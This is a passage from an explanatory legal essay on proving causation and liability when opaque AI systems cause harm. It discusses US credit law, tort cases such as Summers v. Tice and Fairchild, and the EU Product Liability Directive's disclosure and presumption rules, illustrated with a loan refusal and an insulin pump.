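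The bureau withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific, principal reasons. But it removed the regulator's clear statement that opacity is no defence. A refused applicant can still make that argument from the Act, because Congress made no exception for lenders that don't know their own reasons.

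In the loan case, the model's reasons are accurate but the records behind them are false. A different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit bureau's report to name the bureau, and it lets the applicant dispute what the report contains.

### When two causes would each have been enough

Getting compensation is harder than getting an explanation. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's carelessness (the but-for test). Suppose the credit bureau and the payroll firm were both careless and both owed the applicant a duty of care, which courts are often reluctant to recognise when the loss is purely financial. Under Rule A, neither firm's mistake passes the test, so neither firm would owe her compensation, even though she would have got the loan if both had been careful.

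Courts faced this problem long before AI. In a standard example, two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. American courts have generally treated both fires as causes. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, extends this principle to any acts that would each have been enough alone to cause the harm. In the loan case, both data firms are causes under this principle if the model followed Rule A, and under the but-for test if it followed Rule B, so the applicant doesn't have to prove which rule the model followed.

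She does have to rule out that the model didn't use one of the entries. If it used only missed payments, the payroll firm's mistake had no effect. The fires rule applies when each cause is known to have been sufficient, so she can't use the rule to establish that each one was.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. It had almost certainly come from one gun, but nobody could tell which, so Summers couldn't show that either man had probably caused the injury. The Supreme Court of California held both men liable unless one could prove that he hadn't caused it. The court reasoned that both were at fault, that they had put Summers in the position of having to show which of them had shot him, and that defendants are usually better placed to produce the evidence.

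*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) concerned workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Several employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos, and medical experts couldn't determine whose fibres had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that an employer was liable if its carelessness had materially increased the risk. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, it decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to its share of the risk. Parliament quickly reversed that decision for mesothelioma and made each employer liable for the full amount.

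The remedy that fits the loan case depends on what nobody can prove:

| What happened | Result of the but-for test | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The file contained both false entries, and the model followed Rule B | Both firms are causes | None needed |
| The file contained both, and the model followed Rule A | Neither firm is a cause | The rule for two fires |
| Only one false report reached the file, that report was enough, and nobody knows whose it was | One firm is a cause, but the applicant can't prove which | *Summers* |
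| The file contained both, but the lender has deleted the model, which may have ignored one of them | Nobody can tell | *Fairchild*, if a court would extend it |

An English court probably wouldn't extend the *Fairchild* exception to the deleted model. Judges have kept the exception narrow, and the employees in that case lacked proof because of a gap in medical science, not a missing file. Extending it would also be hard on the data firms, which didn't delete the model and couldn't have rerun it to clear themselves. The argument in *Summers* that defendants are better placed to produce evidence applies only to the lender. If the lender should have kept the model, a court would do better to draw conclusions against the lender for destroying evidence.

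### Disclosure under the Product Liability Directive

The EU gives a more general answer in its new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). Under this law, a manufacturer can be liable without being careless, and software counts as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

The loan applicant can't use the Directive, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. She might instead claim under the GDPR, which lets people seek compensation for unlawful uses of their data. To avoid liability, the company would have to prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage, but she would still have to prove that the unlawful use caused her loss.

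The Directive is easier to understand through a case of injury. Suppose opaque software in an insulin pump decides how much insulin to give, and a man wearing the pump is hospitalized with dangerously low blood sugar. The software may have given him too much insulin, or he may have told it that he was about to eat a large meal and then skipped the meal.

Article 9 lets him ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has. He first has to present enough facts to make his claim plausible, such as his hospital records and the pump's last readings. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form. Unlike METR's investigators at OpenAI, the man doesn't need the company's consent. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from him,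 such as a record of his meals.

This may get him logs and test results, but the best evidence might be an experiment. The manufacturer could rerun the pump's software on the same readings, leaving out the meal he had announced, to see whether the dose changed. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and it doesn't expressly let a court order new tests. His country's rules about expert evidence will determine whether he can get such a test.

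### Presumptions and how to rebut them

Article 10 starts from the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them. It then lists situations in which the court must presume part of the case in the claimant's favour:

| Situation | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | It withholds the pump's logs |
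| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The pump lacks a compulsory limit on doses |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | Defect | The pump empties its whole reservoir at once |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | The software is known to give too much insulin, and the man's blood sugar collapsed |
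| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link, or both | The logs show a strange dose, but nobody can work out why the software chose it |

The last row matters most for opaque systems. The claimant has to show both that he faces excessive difficulties, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and that a defect or a causal link is likely. One of the Directive's recitals, the explanatory passages at its beginning, gives the example of a causal link that he could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. He doesn't have to explain how the system's features make proof difficult. Requiring that would be strange, because a claimant who could explain it might not need the help.

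The Directive doesn't define "likely", and how much the presumption helps will depend on the country. Courts in some member states require something close to certainty before they accept a fact, so proving only that a defect is likely would be much easier. In Ireland, a claimant already wins by showing that his case is more probable than not. If "likely" means the same, the presumption adds little there.

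The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the pump gave a normal dose, or that the man would have collapsed on any dose because of another illness. It doesn't have to explain the whole model. But if the logs show a dangerous dose, the manufacturer's inability to explain it will count against the manufacturer, whereas under the ordinary rule it would have been a protection.

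A manufacturer can also avoid liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict or remove this defence. Even if a pump's software is opaque, people can discover by testing that the pump gives too much insulin, without learning which internal process is responsible. The defence should therefore protect only manufacturers whose product failed in a way that no available test would have revealed.

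The Directive is stricter on companies than the but-for test when several of them are involved. If the pump's maker and the software's maker are both liable for the same damage, the man can claim the full amount from either, and the two can then settle their shares between themselves. The manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes him by showing that a third party contributed to the harm.

These rules cover products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December", which closed a one-day gap between the old law and the new.) Member states have until the same date to write the rules into national law, which claimants will rely on in court, and mostly can't make the rules stricter or weaker. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that has no comparable presumptions. Two people with the same model of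 pump could face different burdens of proof if one pump reached the market in November 2026 and the other in January 2027.

### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It might have helped people whose losses the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes the proposal as a set of common rules on disclosing information and on the burden of proof. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

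National law would still have decided which losses deserved compensation. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume a breach of duty if they refused. It would also have helped claimants connect a company's fault to what its AI system did. A court could have presumed that link if the claimant showed three things:

- the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage
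- the breach had probably influenced the system's output
- the output had led to the damage.

For systems that weren't high-risk, the court would also have had to find that the link was excessively difficult to prove. Defendants could have rebutted the presumption in either case.

Suppose the lender had a legal duty to check the reports it received and didn't. If national law compensated people for wrongful refusals, the applicant could have asked the court to presume that this failure led the model to refuse her. She would still have had to prove the breach and her loss. The presumption also wouldn't have applied if the loan officer had made the decision himself using the model's advice, because the proposal's recitals excluded such cases. It would have been a modest improvement, but it addressed causation, the step that opacity makes hardest to prove.

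### Who should carry the uncertainty

The usual argument for these presumptions is that manufacturers know much more about their products than injured people do. According to Chambers' *Defective by design*, this imbalance has long frustrated claims, particularly those involving sophisticated technology. CMS reports that a large proportion of respondents to the consultation before the new Directive saw the burden of proof as an obstacle. These are opinions, so they don't show how many good claims fail for lack of proof. But the imbalance itself is hard to deny, since a lender can rerun its model in seconds and the applicant has no way to run it.

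The burden of proof also affects what companies do before anything goes wrong. If claimants lose whenever the cause is uncertain, a company may be better off with a model nobody can explain and logs it soon deletes. Holding the company liable in such cases gives it a reason to keep records and run tests. The disclosure rule is too weak to do this alone, because a company that never kept a log has nothing to withhold. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but the amended Act delays that duty until 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices.

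Making companies pay can also go too far. Suppose 100 people are hospitalized while wearing a pump with a known defect, and statistics suggest that 60 of them would have been hospitalized even with a sound pump, but nobody can tell which 60. The chance that the defect caused any one person's hospitalization is therefore 40%. If each person has to prove that the defect was probably responsible, all 100 get nothing, including the 40 whom the defect injured. If the court presumes that the defect was responsible in every case, the manufacturer pays for 60 injuries it didn't cause.

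The Product Liability Directive could produce either result. The defect is established and the injury is typical of it, so the court must presume a causal link in all 100 cases. The manufacturer could then use the same statistics to argue that, in each case, the defect probably didn't cause the injury. If that is enough to rebut the presumption, all 100 people lose, but the Directive doesn't specify whether it is.

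Proportional payment, as in *Barker*, would avoid both extremes. The manufacturer would pay each person 40% of their losses, which adds up to roughly the right total. But the 40 people the pump injured would get less than their full losses, and the other 60 would be paid for injuries it didn't cause. That still seems fairer when a company's fault harms many people and reliable statistics exist. It's harder to defend for a single unusual accident, where any percentage would be a guess.

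Companies also object that presumptions could discourage useful products. A pump that prevents a thousand emergencies and causes ten may be a great improvement, but its manufacturer has to pay for the ten, and courts don't reduce the damages because of the thousand it prevented. This would be a serious worry if courts presumed a defect whenever an opaque product was present at an accident, but the Directive requires the claimant to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, or to meet one of the other conditions. The manufacturer can also buy insurance and raise its price slightly, which spreads the cost among everyone who benefits from the pump.

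A harder objection is that the better-informed party may not know the cause either. The two hunters knew no more than Summers did about whose pellet had hit him. The developer of an opaque model may disclose everything it has and still be unable to explain a particular output. The presumption for excessive difficulty applies in this situation, after disclosure, so the claim that the manufacturer is hiding something cannot justify it.

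It needs a different justification, and a reasonable one is that the manufacturer chose to sell a product whose failures it might not be able to explain, profits from the sales, and could have limited the doses or tested the pump for longer. The injured man made none of those choices. The same argument applies to a lender that picks an opaque model when a transparent one would have done nearly as well. It doesn't apply to the credit bureau, which didn't choose the model and can't run it. The bureau should answer for its false record, but the lender should bear the consequences of not knowing what its model did with that record.
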